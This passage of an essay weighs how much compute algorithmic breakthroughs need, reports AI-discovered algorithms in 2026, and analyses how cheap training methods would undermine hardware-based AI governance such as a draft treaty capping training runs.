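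One commenter says that François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks OpenAI set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, because it led companies to stop publishing their best research and drew nearly everyone into work on language models. If so, the failure to find a method that needs far less computing power is weaker evidence that none exists, since fewer people would have been looking for one. But neuroscientists and academic groups with small budgets kept looking, and they haven't found one either.

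### How much compute the search needs

The compute used for past inventions gives some idea of how much it takes to find a better method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that the developers of two leading open models used, and estimates the compute used in the original papers' experiments. A quarter of the improvements took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Roadrunner could have done them in about eleven hours, a 2008 desktop in thirteen years and a 1996 desktop in about 3,200 years.

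Barnett calculated that about half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible if no researcher could use more than eight H100s. Finding them took more compute than is reported in the papers, which leave out most failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research effort can make up for less compute. They collected figures on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy a lot more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of compute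 to researchers when their relative price changes by 1%. Either can largely replace the other if the elasticity is above 1, while a company needs both in fixed proportion if it is near 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute equally, and −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose compute and researchers start with equal weight, and a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. It would do about 330 times as much research if the elasticity is 2.58, and no more than before if it is zero.

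The data aren't enough to tell which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year, a ratio reported only for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

The second estimate may matter less for the claim about small computers, because it assumes that researchers have to test their ideas on something close to the largest models. Someone looking for a method that works on one graphics card can test it at full size on that card. Their obstacle is coming up with the idea, and these companies' spending shows little about how much compute that takes, because they were all scaling up neural networks.

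Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, say the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck is mixed. Small experiments may not show what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already predict some results from very small ones. Chan and colleagues also cite estimates that, once AI does all the research, each 1% improvement in software would lead to a further improvement of 1.2% to 1.9%. Any figure above 1% means that progress speeds up. At these rates, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. A shortage of compute for experiments might get in the way, but some models leave it out, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

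Others point to companies that did well with fewer chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to argue that progress could continue even if the world's stock of compute stopped growing. But DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with its rivals. The reasoning model it built on V3 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all, a computation that would have taken Roadrunner over a century.

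### The algorithms AI found in autumn 2026

In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widespread belief about the best possible method for a famous problem called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a program has to find values for a set of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis held that the work needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof and researchers found simpler ones within days. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis.

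This should make people less confident that no method could need much less computation than the known ones, but it needn't make any program faster. The best earlier method for 3-SAT takes about 2^(0.386n) steps for n variables. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method takes 2^(10n/log₂ n) steps. Its exponent grows more slowly, but it takes fewer steps than the old method only above about 60 million variables, where both need a number of steps with more than seven million digits. The programs people use for such problems rely on shortcuts that work well on typical cases, so a better guarantee for the worst case may not help them.

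The Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies, is a more practical example. Computing it directly takes about n² operations for n samples. A fast method that became standard after 1965 takes about n log n, and many experts thought nobody could do much better. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI found a slightly faster one in October. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026) reports that by late November OpenAI had proved that the best possible method in the standard model takes about n√(log n).

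For a million samples, the direct method takes 10^12 operations and the standard fast one about 2 × 10^7, or 50,000 times fewer. Even with no extra overhead, the best possible method would reduce this by only another factor of about 4.5. A single idea can therefore save almost as much computation as a 1996 desktop would need to save, but this one did so by replacing a very wasteful method, and it left little more to save. Nobody knows whether the brain's way of thinking is more like the wasteful method or the fast one.

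### What a cheap method would do to limits on hardware

Many proposals for controlling dangerous AI rely on limiting large collections of chips, because the chips are expensive and made by only a few companies, and large collections are easy to find. One of the strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings.

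Byrnes's method would escape most of these restrictions. The training run would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the ban's threshold. It would need approval, but 16 H100s running at full speed could finish it unnoticed in about two weeks. Byrnes expected tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method was known. He therefore thought that limits on data centers would help only slightly, and that researchers should work out how to make such an AI safe before anyone found the method.

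Ordinary progress could have the same effect more slowly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. He warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single gaming card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The table starts from 10^27 FLOP, a hypothetical figure for training such a model today. It also includes a slower rate, a factor of 1.5 each year, from experiments on small training runs.

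| Fall in the compute needed each year | Years until the run fits under the treaty's ban | Years until one RTX 4090 could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17 | 32 |
| 3 times | 6 | 12 |
| 60 times | 2 | 3 |

Barnett considers both continued progress in algorithms and the arrival of a new kind of method almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn an idea. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the point to rules meant to identify dangerous AI by how much compute it uses when it runs, because that amount also falls.

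The simplest response is to lower the limits as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving regulators the power to do this quickly. But each reduction would bring more universities, small companies and eventually gamers under the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Sara Hooker objects to fixed limits altogether, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and danger is uncertain and changes fast.

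Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms and enforce this with interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. Barnett thinks enforcement is easier because few people can advance the most capable AI, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret. This helps much less in Byrnes's scenario, where the dangerous work consists of small experiments that researchers publish freely online. Byrnes points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but that it spread anyway and the courts found the restriction unconstitutional. Interviewing people will achieve even less if AI systems do the research.

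Limits on compute could also encourage the search for methods that need less of it. Barnett considered this plausible in his study of the 36 improvements, and one of Byrnes's commenters expected limits to bring human-level AI sooner for this reason. Evidence from large models suggests the opposite. If most progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a treaty that stopped that growth would also slow the algorithmic progress that could undermine the treaty, and the faster rates in the table would no longer apply. The treaty would do little to prevent a wholly new idea, but it would still hold back the methods that people already know how to scale up.

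Someone who believes old computers are enough would have to go much further. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to work out which machines would be safe for anyone to have.

| Computer | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Author's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 2.5 × 10^4 | 64 KB | almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 8 MB | probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 1.35 × 10^10 | 4 GB | unknown |
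| IBM's Watson (2011) | 8 × 10^13 | 16 TB | probably dangerous |
| One of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2023 | 6 × 10^16 | 1,000 TB | almost certainly dangerous |

The Commodore 64 is judged too weak because a vocabulary of 20,000 words wouldn't fit in its memory without compression, let alone the words' meanings. The case against the Cray-1 rests mainly on nobody having built a general AI with that much computing power in half a century, a failure McCarthy would have blamed on the programmers. A legal limit on computing power would have to be perhaps a thousand times lower than the safe level, because people could join many permitted computers together. Governments would also have to stop the production of fast chips and remove the existing ones. The author would gladly swap a modern PC for an 8-megahertz machine if that removed the danger, but few people or governments are likely to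 agree.
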